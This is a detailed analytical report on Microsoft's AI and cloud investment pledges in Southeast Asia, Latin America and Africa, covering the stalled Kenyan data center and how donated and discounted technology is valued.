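Middle East AI News' *Microsoft, Kuwait plan new AI-ready Azure region* listed one active Microsoft cloud region in the UAE and one in Qatar, which the company was expanding. It listed four more as planned, in Kuwait, Abu Dhabi, Dammam and Riyadh. The last two are both in Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft's own announcements describe one region with three sites. In Kuwait, Microsoft had announced only an "intent to establish" a region, so its spending there could still be small at the end of the decade.

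## Southeast Asia and Latin America: the pledges of 2024

Microsoft made four more country pledges in 2024. Nadella visited Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia between 30 April and 2 May, and announced sums for Indonesia and Malaysia but not for Thailand. On a second trip, in September, he announced a pledge for Mexico, and Microsoft announced one for Brazil two days later. The four pledges total about $7.9 billion, less than half of what the company later pledged to India for 2026 to 2029, and they end sooner, in 2027 or 2028.

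Thailand received a dollar figure in March 2026. The yearly averages in the table are calculated from Microsoft's sums and periods.

| Country | Announced | Sum | Stated period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 30 April 2024 | $1.7 billion | four years | $425 million |
| Malaysia | 2 May 2024 | $2.2 billion | four years | $550 million |
| Mexico | 24 September 2024 | $1.3 billion | three years | $433 million |
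| Brazil | 26 September 2024 | 14.7 billion reais, then about $2.7 billion | three years | $900 million |
| Thailand | 31 March 2026 | more than $1 billion | 2026 to 2028 | $333 million |

### Indonesia

Microsoft (2024) said it would invest $1.7 billion in Indonesia, covering cloud and AI infrastructure, AI training and support for software developers. It called this its largest investment in its 29 years there. Gao, Rai and Asmara (2024), in *Satya Nadella says Microsoft will pump $1.7bn into Indonesia*, described a wider rush of big technology companies into Southeast Asia at the time.

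Microsoft had already planned some of this infrastructure in February 2021, when it launched Berdayakan Indonesia ("Empower Indonesia"), a program that included the company's first data center region in the country. That region, Indonesia Central, opened to customers on 15 April 2025, according to Microsoft's *General Availability of Indonesia Central Cloud Region* (2025), about a year after the 2024 pledge. The company held a launch event in Jakarta on 27 May. A region of three availability zones usually takes more than a year to plan and build, so Microsoft had probably paid for some of it before the pledge's four years began.

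At the launch, Microsoft (2025) said the pledge covered 2024 to 2028. VOI's *Microsoft Expands AI Infrastructure And Cloud Services In Indonesia* (2025) reported the same sum and dates that November, when the company added more AI services to the region. The end date is slightly uncertain because four years from the announcement would end in April 2028, while "2024 to 2028" could extend to December.

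Microsoft has also said that further investment could make Indonesia Central one of its largest regions in Asia "over the coming years". The $1.7 billion pledge looks small for that, since it averages less than a tenth of the yearly sum for India, though the sum for India covers several regions and probably a large payroll. If Indonesia Central grows that much, Microsoft will probably have to spend more than it pledged or do much of the building after 2028.

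The launch announcement also includes a forecast that Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers will generate $15.2 billion in new economic value in Indonesia from 2025 to 2028. The forecast comes from a study by the research firm IDC that Microsoft sponsored. The figure is almost nine times Microsoft's pledge to Indonesia, but none of it is a promise to spend. It equals Microsoft's pledge to the UAE only by coincidence. IDC made a similar forecast for Malaysia, of $10.9 billion in new revenue.

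### Malaysia and the second region in Johor

The $2.2 billion Malaysian pledge covers a wider range of work. Microsoft (2024) listed cloud and AI infrastructure, training, a national AI center, cybersecurity work with the government and support for developers, but did not say how much each would receive. As in Indonesia, the first cloud region had already been part of a 2021 program, Bersama Malaysia ("Together with Malaysia").

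Microsoft opened its Malaysia West cloud region near Kuala Lumpur on 28 May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The Star's *Microsoft launches Malaysia West Cloud region, its first in the country* (2025) described it as part of the company's $2.2 billion investment.

Microsoft is also building a second region, Southeast Asia 3, in the southern city of Johor Bahru. Microsoft (2025) published details of the region's cooling system and backup generators in November 2025 but gave no cost. W.Media's *Microsoft launches its second cloud region in Malaysia* (2025) reported that the region was part of the existing $2.2 billion plan, and Rojas (2026) reported the same a year later in *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru*. The region should therefore add nothing to a total of Microsoft's pledges, although Judson Althoff, who heads the company's commercial business, spoke of "our expanded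 investment", which could suggest new money.

News coverage has made the Johor project look more finished and newer than it is. W.Media's headline used the word "launches", although the region had not opened. In November 2026, a year after Althoff's speech, Xinhua's *Microsoft expands Malaysia cloud infrastructure* (2026) presented the region as an expansion. It also dated the opening of Malaysia West to "earlier this year", although it opened in May 2025. A reader could easily take the Johor region for a new commitment. According to Rojas, Microsoft had not set a firm opening date for Johor as of 11 November 2026.

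Rojas also reported that Southeast Asia 3 should become Microsoft's largest region in Southeast Asia. The $2.2 billion pledge seems too small to cover that as well as Malaysia West, the training and the government projects. It averages $550 million a year for everything, while Microsoft plans about $1.4 billion a year in the UAE for capital expenditure alone. The pledge's four years also end in May 2028. If the Johor region opened in mid-2027, less than a year would remain, and most of the region's growth would come later. Malaysia's part of the $50 billion could therefore be well above what the pledge suggests.

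### Thailand, where the sum came later

On 1 May 2024, between visits to Indonesia and Malaysia, Nadella announced in Bangkok a new cloud region for Thailand. Microsoft (2024) described the region and a training program but did not say how much it would invest. Thailand's digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, said that talks had begun only in late 2023, so it might be too early for a figure, according to Bangkok Post's *Making sense of Microsoft's local outlays*. Adam Simmons, an analyst at the research provider Dgtl Infra, told the newspaper that when no amount is given, negotiations are often still going on.

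Almost two years later, Smith met Thailand's prime minister in Bangkok and gave the figure. Microsoft said it planned to invest more than $1 billion from 2026 to 2028 in "cloud and AI infrastructure and ongoing operations". Further down, the announcement describes an investment of more than $1 billion in data center infrastructure, without mentioning operations, so, as with India, it is unclear how much of the money is capital expenditure. Microsoft also announced partnerships with several Thai companies, including the data center operator True IDC, but did not say whether it would rent space from them.

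The Next Web's *Microsoft commits $1 billion to Thailand for cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) dated the announcement to 31 March 2026 and wrongly called the sum Microsoft's largest publicly announced investment in Southeast Asia. The Malaysian pledge is about twice as large, and the Indonesian one is also larger.

The Thai region was not yet operating at that point. A Microsoft spokesperson wrote on 30 March that the company was working to build its Thai infrastructure and referred to what it would do "once completed" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft's response to allegations*, 2026).

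The Thai pledge came six weeks after Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion. The money is very likely part of that total, because Smith and Crampton had included Southeast Asia in it and the Thai spending is due before the end of the decade. Microsoft had probably planned at least some of this spending by February. If so, the $50 billion already included money for Thailand, which had no published sum, and a list of the pledges public then would have been incomplete.

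The Thai pledges also show how much a headline total depends on the period it covers. The Bangkok Post noted that in 2022 AWS announced plans to spend more than $5 billion on a Thai cloud region over 15 years. That is five times Microsoft's figure, but both average about $333 million a year.

### Mexico's two pledges

Microsoft had already pledged $1.1 billion to Mexico before Nadella's visit. The five-year plan, announced in February 2020, covered the company's first cloud region in the country, university laboratories, training and other projects (Microsoft, 2020). The region is in the state of Querétaro (Mexico News Daily, *Microsoft opens new data center region in Querétaro*) and opened in May 2024.

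On 24 September 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced a "new investment" of $1.3 billion in Mexico over three years for AI infrastructure and skills, better connectivity and the use of AI by small and medium-sized businesses. Nadella said Microsoft was "doubling down on bringing more capacity to Mexico", according to Reuters' *Microsoft to spend $1.3 billion in Mexico on cloud, AI tech* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to invest $1.3 billion in Mexico to enhance AI infrastructure* (2024) noted that the company did not say how much capacity. The Querétaro region had opened four months before Nadella announced the second pledge, so it is not evidence of progress on that pledge.

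There is no sign that Microsoft counted any money twice. AméricaEconomía quoted Nadella as saying that the $1.3 billion was "additional", and the company's announcement used the word "new". The two sums therefore total $2.4 billion for the period from February 2020 to September 2027.

The periods do overlap by about five months. If Microsoft spent at an even pace, it had about $90 million of the first pledge left when it announced the second. If it then moved unfinished projects from the old plan into the new one, it could have counted up to that amount twice, or more if its spending had fallen behind schedule. Microsoft has not published its spending under either plan, so double counting is possible, but $90 million is only 7% of the second pledge.

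Even without double counting, $2.4 billion is the wrong amount to compare with the $50 billion, because Microsoft spent most of the first $1.1 billion too early to be included. If the $50 billion count starts in July 2024, the earliest start date considered so far, it would include only about $140 million of the 2020 plan, assuming Microsoft spent that money at an even pace. If the count starts in January 2026, it would include none.

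Adding a 2021 investment figure for Indonesia or Malaysia to the 2024 sum could count the same buildings twice, because Microsoft first planned the Indonesia Central and Malaysia West cloud regions under its 2021 programs and then presented them as progress on its 2024 pledges. Double counting is much less of a risk in Mexico, where the company finished the first region before it made the second pledge.

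### Brazil and the exchange rate

Brazil's pledge is the largest of the four from 2024 and seems to have the narrowest purpose. Microsoft (2024) said it would spend 14.7 billion reais over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. It said it would "also" train five million people, which suggests the training money is separate. The same announcement mentions a wind power contract and purchases of carbon credits from Brazilian forest projects. Those are probably outside the sum too, though Microsoft does not say so.

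The money goes toward expanding several data center campuses in São Paulo state. Microsoft already had two cloud regions in Brazil, one in São Paulo state since 2014 and another in Rio de Janeiro since 2020. It did not promise a third, so progress can't be measured against an opening date, as it could for Indonesia Central. The announcement also gives no capacity target for the campuses.

Microsoft set this pledge at 14.7 billion reais, so its dollar value changes with the exchange rate. The usual figure of $2.7 billion implies a rate of about 5.44 reais to the dollar. In December 2024, less than three months after the announcement, a dollar cost more than 6 reais, and the pledge was worth less than $2.45 billion. The table shows the value at several rates.

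| Reais per dollar | Value of 14.7 billion reais |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | $2.94 billion |
| 5.44 | $2.70 billion |
| 5.50 | $2.67 billion |
| 6.00 | $2.45 billion |

The highest and lowest values differ by $490 million, more than a third of the Mexican pledge. That is only about 1% of the $50 billion, so the exchange rate barely affects the total, though it matters a good deal for the Brazilian pledge.

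A single day's exchange rate gives only an approximation, because Microsoft will spend the money over three years. If it spends 4.9 billion reais each year, at rates of 5.4, 6 and 5 reais to the dollar, the yearly amounts would be about $907 million, $817 million and $980 million, which again add up to $2.7 billion. If it spent most of the money in the second year, the total would be lower at the same rates.

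The exchange rate can also change what the money buys. Microsoft pays for construction workers and local electricity in reais, but imported servers and chips usually have dollar prices. If the real falls from 5.44 to 6 to the dollar, a fixed budget in reais buys about 9% less imported equipment. Microsoft may instead have set its budget in dollars and converted it for a Brazilian audience. In that case it would still spend $2.7 billion, or 16.2 billion reais at the weaker rate, and exceed its pledge without building anything extra.

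### Chile

Microsoft announced a Chilean cloud region as part of its Transforma Chile plan and opened it on 18 June 2025. In Microsoft's post on the opening, Fernando López Iervasi, its president for Spanish-speaking South America, said the plan drives progress on the country's digital agenda.

Convergencialatina's *Microsoft Inaugurates three data centers in Chile* (2025) reported that the project dated from 2020 and "initially involved" $500 million. This figure for the original project comes from a trade publication and has no stated period, so it is weaker evidence than the sums Microsoft announced for Mexico or Brazil. Even if it is accurate, Microsoft probably spent most of the money before the data centers opened, and little of it would count toward the $50 billion.

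It is safest to leave Chile out of a sum of country pledges but assume that the $50 billion includes some spending there, because Smith and Crampton named South America as one of their regions.

### When the pledges run out

None of these pledges lasts until the end of the decade. The pledges to Mexico and Brazil run to September 2027, those to Indonesia and Malaysia to about the spring of 2028, and the one to Thailand to the end of 2028. If Microsoft spends each sum evenly and Brazil's is worth $2.7 billion, the five pledges together provide about $2.6 billion in 2026, $2.3 billion in 2027 and $700 million in 2028.

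In 2029 Microsoft will still have to pay for electricity, staff and new servers in the regions it opened in 2025, and Johor may still be growing. If the company kept spending at its 2026 rate, it would spend about $7.9 billion from 2027 through 2029. These pledges cover $2.9 billion of that. The other $5 billion, a tenth of the $50 billion, would have to be spending beyond the pledges.

Microsoft may announce new pledges as the old ones expire, as it did in Mexico. If it pledged another $1.3 billion to Mexico over the three years from September 2027, the total announced since 2024 would double to $2.6 billion, but annual spending would remain $433 million.

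## South Africa and Kenya

Microsoft announced data center plans for Kenya in May 2024 and for South Africa in March 2025. The South African pledge is small, at about $297 million, and adds to data centers the company already runs. The Kenyan plan had a headline figure of $1 billion and stalled before construction began.

### South Africa's 5.4 billion rand

Smith announced the South African pledge in Johannesburg on 6 March 2025, with President Cyril Ramaphosa present. Microsoft (2025) said it planned to spend 5.4 billion rand ($297 million) by the end of 2027 to expand its cloud and AI infrastructure in the country. The dollar value comes from Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Plans $297 Million South Africa AI Investment* (2025). Microsoft said it had invested 20.4 billion rand (about $1.1 billion at the same exchange rate) over the previous three years in data centers in Johannesburg and Cape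 Town.

The new pledge is about a quarter of the earlier spending, although it covers almost as long a period. If each sum were spread evenly, Microsoft's yearly spending in South Africa would fall by more than 70%, from 6.8 billion rand before the announcement to about 1.9 billion after it, while its spending in India rises steeply.

The real fall may be smaller, because Microsoft may have spent the 20.4 billion rand over more than three years. TechCentral reported that Smith, at the Johannesburg event, put Microsoft's spending on its South African data centers at more than 20 billion rand "to date". Microsoft opened its South African cloud region in 2019, according to ITWeb's *Microsoft readies new data centre campus* (2024). If it spent the 20.4 billion rand over the six years from 2019, the yearly average was 3.4 billion, and the new pledge would lower it by about 44%. Microsoft may also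 spend more than it pledged, for example on replacement servers.

Most of the 5.4 billion rand is probably capital expenditure. Microsoft tied the sum to infrastructure and described a plan to pay for 50,000 certification exams separately, though Bloomberg Law reported that the same money would cover the exams. The difference is minor because, at an illustrative price of $200 each, the exams would cost $10 million, or about 3% of the pledge.

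Microsoft's March 2025 pledge to invest 5.4 billion rand in South Africa was reported again in 2026 at a higher dollar value. Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that Microsoft had announced a $329 million investment in the country that April, but Joburg ETC's *Microsoft secures land for future South Africa data centre growth* and Williams's *Microsoft Invests R5.4 Billion in South Africa's Cloud Infrastructure* both make clear that the April news concerned the 2025 pledge. The dollar figure rose from $297 million because the rand had strengthened from about 18.2 to the dollar to about 16.4, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

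Microsoft said in April that it is using the money to secure land for future data centers, improve power and water supplies, and add capacity in its existing regions. A year earlier, Smith had talked mostly about GPUs, and said South Africa was getting "more than its share" of them. A company needs land and utility connections before it can build and install chips, so Microsoft seems to be using part of the pledge to prepare for data centers it will pay for later, perhaps after 2027.

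Microsoft is building a data center in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, according to its *South Africa* page for local communities. This is the clearest sign of progress, and the site is probably the Centurion campus that ITWeb reported on in February 2024, thirteen months before the pledge. As in Hyderabad, Microsoft may be paying for one site from two announced sums. Neither Joburg ETC nor Williams reported how much of the 5.4 billion rand Microsoft had spent.

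### Who was to pay for the Kenyan project

Microsoft and G42 announced the Kenyan package on 22 May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. Its main project was a data center campus at Olkaria, about 100 kilometers northwest of Nairobi. The campus was to run entirely on the area's geothermal power and house a new East African region of Azure. The announcement divided the work as follows.

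| Part of the package | Who was to do it |
|---|---|
| Olkaria data center campus | G42 and local partners |
| East Africa cloud region | Microsoft and G42 |
| AI model in Swahili and English | G42 |
| Innovation lab and digital training | Microsoft and G42 |
| Undersea and overland cables | G42 and Emirati partners, supporting Kenya |
| Wireless internet access | Microsoft and local partners |

The $1 billion covered the whole package, so the data center accounted for only part of it. G42 was to "lead the arrangement" of the money, in collaboration with Microsoft and other stakeholders. The money could therefore come from G42's own funds, from partners or from lenders. The companies did not say how much each would contribute, and Microsoft did not promise any amount of its own.

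Later reports left out this detail. Jaiswal (2026) wrote for Reuters that Microsoft had partnered with G42 to invest $1 billion in a data center. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) called it Microsoft's data center, which is understandable because it would have run Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft's costs would have depended on contracts that the companies did not publish. If G42 and its partners owned the campus, Microsoft might have rented space and either bought or rented the servers. G42 could also have funded work at Olkaria with some of the $1.5 billion that Microsoft paid for G42 shares.

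The Kenyan government was probably going to contribute as well. Officials told Semafor that in 2025 the technology ministry had asked the National Treasury to approve a concept note for the project and unlock the required funding, but they did not say how much money was involved. The $1 billion has three possible payers and no published split, so it would be wrong to treat it as a Microsoft pledge or add it to the company's other country pledges.

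The agreement was also at an early stage. Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's technology ministry planned to sign a letter of intent during the visit. Such a letter sets out what the parties hope to agree and does not normally oblige them to spend anything. The cloud region was due to open within 24 months of the signing of "definitive agreements". News reports gave the target as May 2026, which was 24 months after the announcement. If the project needed the full 24 months, the partners could meet that date only by signing the definitive agreements almost immediately.

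In March 2024, two months before Microsoft's announcement, G42 signed a memorandum with EcoCloud, a Kenyan developer, to build a geothermal-powered data center in Kenya (Mungadze, 2024, *Kenya gets $1bn digital support from Microsoft, G42*). Part of the $1 billion was therefore for a project that G42 had already made public.

### Ruto's explanation: too little electricity

Ruto has said that the project would need more electricity than Kenya could spare. He told Kenyans living in Doha in November 2025 that one data center required 1,000 megawatts when the country had 2,300, according to The Mount Kenya Times. He repeated the point in Nairobi around the end of April 2026, giving Kenya's capacity as about 3,000 megawatts. He said that switching on the data center would mean cutting off power to half the country.

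The 1,000 megawatts was a long-term goal, and the first phase needed only 100. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* put Kenya's installed capacity at 3,000 to 3,200 megawatts, its record peak demand at 2,444 and the output of the Olkaria plants at about 950. The percentages below are based on those figures, with installed capacity taken as 3,000 megawatts.

| Compared with | First phase, 100 MW | Full plan, 1,000 MW |
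|---|---|---|
| Kenya's installed capacity, 3,000 MW | 3% | 33% |
| Record peak demand, 2,444 MW | 4% | 41% |
| Output at Olkaria, 950 MW | 11% | 105% |

Ruto was right that the existing grid could not support the full plan, though "half the country" is an exaggeration. The full data center would have used more electricity than Olkaria produces. Global Finance's *Kenya's Power Grid Limits Tech Growth* gave a higher installed capacity, 3,840 megawatts, but the data center would have taken about a quarter of even that.

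The shortage is a much weaker explanation for why the first phase stalled. On paper, Kenya has at least 550 megawatts more capacity than its record peak demand. Some of that is unavailable at any given time, because plants need maintenance and wind and water supplies vary. Still, adding 100 megawatts of demand was manageable, at least compared with 1,000, and the companies could have built the first phase and waited for more power plants before expanding.

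The $1 billion was probably meant for this early phase, since the companies called it an "initial investment". Spread over the full 1,000 megawatts, it would be $1 million per megawatt, far too little for a modern data center. Ruto was therefore comparing Kenya's power supply with a project much larger than $1 billion could buy.

He also had a political reason to stress electricity. He faces an election in 2027, and he used the project as an example while defending a disputed plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, partly by selling state assets.

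### Bloomberg's explanation: no guaranteed payments

On 10 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a different cause. People familiar with the talks said Microsoft and G42 had asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. The government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026).

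The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* used "offtake", the energy industry's term for an agreed purchase of a plant's output, such as a power station's electricity. In this kind of offtake contract, the buyer promises to buy a fixed amount each year and usually has to pay even if it uses less. The Kenyan state would have been buying computing capacity.

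Suppose a data center needs $200 million a year to cover its running costs and repay its investors, and the government guarantees to buy $120 million of capacity a year. If its ministries use only $30 million of it, the government still pays the full $120 million, including $90 million for capacity it doesn't use. The owner then needs $80 million from banks, startups and other customers. Without the guarantee, it would need $170 million from them.

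Investors ask for such promises because they pay for most of a data center before it earns anything. They cannot move the building if customers don't come, and the chips lose value as better ones come out. Lenders also tend to offer better terms when a borrower has a customer under contract.

There was a considerable risk of having too few customers in East Africa. The region's working data centers had a total load of just 30 megawatts, according to a 2025 industry report cited in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). The first phase at Olkaria would have been more than three times that size.

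Some demand also appears to be unmet. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, 85% more than the world average, according to figures allAfrica quoted from Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks prices. Rees blamed limited supply and expensive energy. But high prices also keep customers away, so they alone don't show that Microsoft and G42 could have found enough customers for 100 megawatts of capacity.

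Kenya had offered weaker support in the 2024 announcement than the proposed guarantee would have provided. It was to adopt a "cloud-first" policy that would permit and encourage government bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud. The guarantee would have required the state to make annual payments.

Sandy Okoth, a director at the government's investment agency, Invest Kenya, said G42 had wanted state-backed guarantees for the expansion to full size. He said this would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment". In the imaginary case above, the government would owe $1.2 billion over ten years to use a data center it did not own. Kenya instead offered cheaper electricity outside peak hours and a way for companies to buy power directly from private producers over the state's lines. These offers would reduce a data center's costs but would not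 bring it customers.

### How the two explanations fit together

The payment dispute seems to be the more direct cause. Okoth named power as a problem too, but called the division of risk the main obstacle. The Treasury's refusal to approve the concept note also suggests that money was the problem. By August 2025, when Kenyan officials met Microsoft executives, it was clear that the data center would miss its May 2026 date. Ruto made his remarks in Doha three months later.

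The project's size made both problems worse. The government would have had to find ten times as much electricity for the full plan as for the first phase and, if the guarantee grew in line with capacity, promise ten times as much money. Smaller projects have fared better. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data center in Kenya in September 2025.

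Some uncertainty remains because Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Microsoft and G42 declined to comment. Okoth spoke on the record, but he works for an agency of the government that turned down the guarantee.

### The project in late 2026

Kenyan officials denied that the project was dead. John Tanui, the top civil servant at the information ministry, said in May that "it is not failed or withdrawn", as Jaiswal reported. He said the scale of the data center "still requires some structuring" and that power needs were under discussion. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, made a similar statement in *Kenya's Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies* (Lusige, 2026). He said Ruto had only meant that Kenya must expand its power supply, which the government wants to raise to 10,000 megawatts by 2030.

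A 60-megawatt data center with EcoCloud was also still under discussion in May. EcoCloud was G42's original partner, so the project could become a smaller replacement for the Olkaria plan.

Other publications treated the project as over. Global Finance called it "abandoned", and allAfrica's June article reported that it "did not proceed". Some coverage of Microsoft's staff changes still implied that an opening was near. Early in the year, TechCabal's *Microsoft begins search for new Kenya country manager as Phyllis Migwi exits* described Microsoft as preparing to bring the region online. ITWeb Africa's *Microsoft names East Africa lead* used almost the same words months later, when Angela Nganga took over the vacant post. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called Kenya Microsoft's "most stalled African project", which fits the evidence much better.

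Microsoft told employees on 12 October that it was closing the engineering operations of its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi, according to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). The center had 500 employees in 2024. Its closure may have set back another part of the package, the planned innovation lab, where the center's developers were supposed to train and mentor people.

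Oracle, a rival cloud company, plans a more modest project in Nairobi, putting its cloud region in a data center run by iXAfrica rather than building a campus. Tanui met an Oracle executive on 13 November to discuss progress, and the region was moving closer to launch, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*.

### The stall and the $50 billion

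There is no sign that Microsoft changed the $50 billion figure after the Kenyan project stalled, and it may have had no reason to. It announced the figure six months after the August 2025 meeting, so Smith and Crampton could already have assumed that little or no money would go to Olkaria. Even if Microsoft had planned to pay the whole $1 billion, that would have been 2% of the total.

Microsoft can also serve Kenyan customers from data centers elsewhere. The 2024 announcement allowed for Kenya to use cloud services from the UAE before its own data center was ready, and Smith said the GPUs in South Africa would be useful to the rest of the continent. Spending in South Africa or Kenya could count toward the $50 billion.

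The two African plans show that an announced sum can be a poor guide to actual spending. In South Africa, Microsoft is expanding a business it already owns and can decide when to spend the 5.4 billion rand, although it still needs land, power and water. In Kenya, the $1 billion depended on G42 raising the money, the Treasury accepting a long-term cost and the grid supplying enough electricity. More than a year after the announcement, the developers had not broken ground. Microsoft has never said how much of the $50 billion, if any, was for Kenya, so it is impossible to tell whether the delay reduced its planned spending or moved the money to another country.

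## Skills training, donated technology and discounts

Besides data centers, Microsoft's spending in the Global South in fiscal year 2025 included more than $2 billion for cash grants, donated technology, training programs and products sold below the market price. Smith and Crampton did not say how much went to each category or how Microsoft values them. The valuation method matters because a $1 discount can cost a company far less than a $1 cash grant.

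### How to value each kind of help

A cash grant costs Microsoft its face value. Microsoft also offers nonprofits "technology grants" for Azure, Microsoft 365 and other cloud products, but these count as donated technology. Training costs what the company pays for teachers, course materials and partner organizations, though it could instead assign a price to a free course and report that amount.

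Donated products are harder to value. CECP's *Giving in Numbers Valuation Guide* (2023) tells companies that take part in a survey of corporate giving to count product donations at fair market value. The US tax authority defines this as the price a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on when neither has to trade, according to Texas State University's *Donor Gift-in-Kind Form*. But software often has several market prices, since a company may charge a bank more than a school for the same product.

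Universities that receive such gifts value them differently. Case Western Reserve University's *Crediting guidelines* value donated software at its discounted price for education. Texas State University does not count the use of software as a charitable gift, which would presumably exclude a free cloud subscription. These rules are for fundraisers and don't bind Microsoft, but they show how much the choice of price can change a total.

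Discounts raise a further problem because the customer still pays something. CECP tells companies to leave out any giving for which they expect full or partial repayment or a direct benefit, which on a plain reading would exclude many discounted sales. CECP also generally excludes state-run recipients, and many of the schools that Microsoft supplies are presumably public. Microsoft did not claim to follow this standard for the $2 billion, and it used the word "invested", which is broader than "donated".

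### A hypothetical example

Suppose a software subscription has a list price of $100 a year and costs Microsoft $10 a year to provide. A school system needs 10,000 subscriptions. The table compares three ways Microsoft could help, and it values donations and discounts against the list price. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of help | Reported value | Direct cost to Microsoft | Payment from the schools |
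|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | none |
| Free subscriptions | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | none |
| Subscriptions at $25 each | $750,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |

In the discounted sale, Microsoft reports an investment of $750,000 and takes in $150,000 more than its direct costs. If it used the education price of $25 as the market value, the free subscriptions would count as an investment of only $250,000 and the discount as zero.

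Microsoft loses money on a discount if the school would otherwise have paid the full price. Many schools in poorer countries could not have done so, so the revenue Microsoft gives up is probably well below the reported discount. Direct cost leaves out the expense of developing the software, and it is a poor guide to how useful the subscriptions are to the schools.

AI services are also more expensive to give away than office software. Every answer from a model uses chips and electricity, and when computing capacity is short, a free user may take the place of a paying one. The $10 in the example could be much too low for AI services.

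Donated cloud services also create a risk of double counting. They run in Microsoft's data centers, and their list price has to cover the cost of the servers. If the $8 billion that Microsoft reported for infrastructure includes some of those servers, adding the list price of the services counts part of their cost twice.

### Why the worldwide totals are so large

Microsoft's *The 2024 Impact Summary* (2024) reports that the company gave 375,000 nonprofits, public libraries and museums $4.7 billion in donated and discounted technology in fiscal year 2024. Microsoft had earlier reported $2.5 billion for 295,000 nonprofits, then $3.2 billion for 302,000, a rise of 29% in one year.

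The number of nonprofits rose by about 2% in that year, so nearly all the growth came from a higher value per organization, which rose from about $8,500 to $10,600. Nonprofits may have taken more products or more expensive ones, or list prices may have risen. In the example above, if Microsoft raised the list price from $100 to $110 and kept charging schools $25, its reported discount would grow by 13% even though the schools received nothing extra.

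South Africa is the only country in the earlier sections for which Microsoft gave a comparable figure. In March 2025 Microsoft said its donated and discounted software for South African schools, nonprofits, libraries and museums had exceeded $100 million over the past year. Its 5.4 billion rand infrastructure pledge there averages about the same, $105 million a year, but the software probably costs Microsoft much less to provide than the infrastructure.

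### Microsoft Elevate and its $4 billion

On 9 July 2025 Microsoft (2025) launched Microsoft Elevate, an organization that combines its technology support, donations and sales for schools, community colleges and nonprofits. It replaced Microsoft Philanthropies and took in Tech for Social Impact, the team that served nonprofits. Microsoft promised to donate more than $4 billion worldwide over five years "in cash and AI and cloud technology".

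This averages $800 million a year worldwide, or 40% of what Microsoft said it had invested in the Global South alone in fiscal year 2025. A worldwide budget should be larger than a regional one, so the two figures must measure different things. The table compares them with two other worldwide totals.

| Amount | Area | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $2 billion | Global South | Fiscal year 2025 | Cash grants, donated technology, training and discounts |
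| More than $4 billion | Worldwide | Five years from July 2025 | Cash and AI and cloud technology for schools, colleges and nonprofits |
| $4.7 billion | Worldwide | Fiscal year 2024 | Donated and discounted technology for nonprofits, libraries and museums |
| More than $5 billion | Worldwide | One year from March 2026 | Discounts, donations and grants for nonprofits |

The last total in the table, from Microsoft's *Empowering the nonprofit sector to meet tomorrow’s challenges* (2026), is what Microsoft expected to provide in one year. It is larger than the amount Elevate is due to donate in five years, most likely because it includes discounts. Microsoft did not mention discounts in the Elevate pledge, and GeekWire's *As AI reshapes its workforce, Microsoft commits $4 billion* described that money as cash and donated technology.

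By a rough calculation, discounts could account for $4.2 billion, or 84%, of the $5 billion. This assumes that Elevate gives its whole $800 million a year to nonprofits and that Microsoft makes no other grants or donations to them. At the same share, about $320 million of the $2 billion for the Global South would be left for grants, donated technology and training. The true share could be much lower, because Microsoft may make some of its long-standing donations outside the Elevate pledge, and the $2 billion includes training and help for schools.

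Training may also explain some of the gap. Elevate runs Microsoft's training programs, but Microsoft described the $4 billion as donations to institutions, so it may pay for courses separately. None of the $4 billion can be in the $2 billion, because fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before Elevate began.

Elevate is also partly a business, and Microsoft said it would reinvest a share of the profits in nonprofit programs. Some of the money for donations may therefore come from sales to other schools and charities. In December 2026, Microsoft still listed the $4 billion on its Impact Summary page as an investment over "the next five years", with no figure for how much it had given so far.

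### The training targets

Microsoft attached a training target to each of its main country pledges. In Thailand, it set the target before announcing how much money it would commit there. It set the targets for Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand in 2024, and the progress figures below come from posts it published in 2025.

| Country | People to train | Dates | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
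| India | 20 million, raised from 10 million | Set in January 2025, raised in December 2025, due by 2030 | 5.6 million trained by December 2025 |
| Brazil | 5 million | September 2024, with a three-year investment pledge | – |
| Mexico | 5 million | September 2024, with a three-year investment pledge | – |
| South Africa | 1 million | Early 2025, due by 2026 | 150,000 trained in 2024, before the target |
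| UAE | 1 million | Updated in November 2025 | 58,000 credentialed on one learning platform |
| Indonesia | 840,000 | April 2024, with a four-year investment pledge | – |
| Malaysia | 200,000 | May 2024, with a four-year investment pledge | – |
| Thailand | 100,000 | May 2024, with a new cloud region | – |

Together, the targets cover about 33 million people, 60% of them in India. The targets bear little relation to population size. The UAE's target of one million is about 9% of its population, while India's 20 million is roughly 1.4% and Thailand's 100,000 is less than 0.2%. The UAE already led the world in AI use, so it needed basic training less than the other countries on the list.

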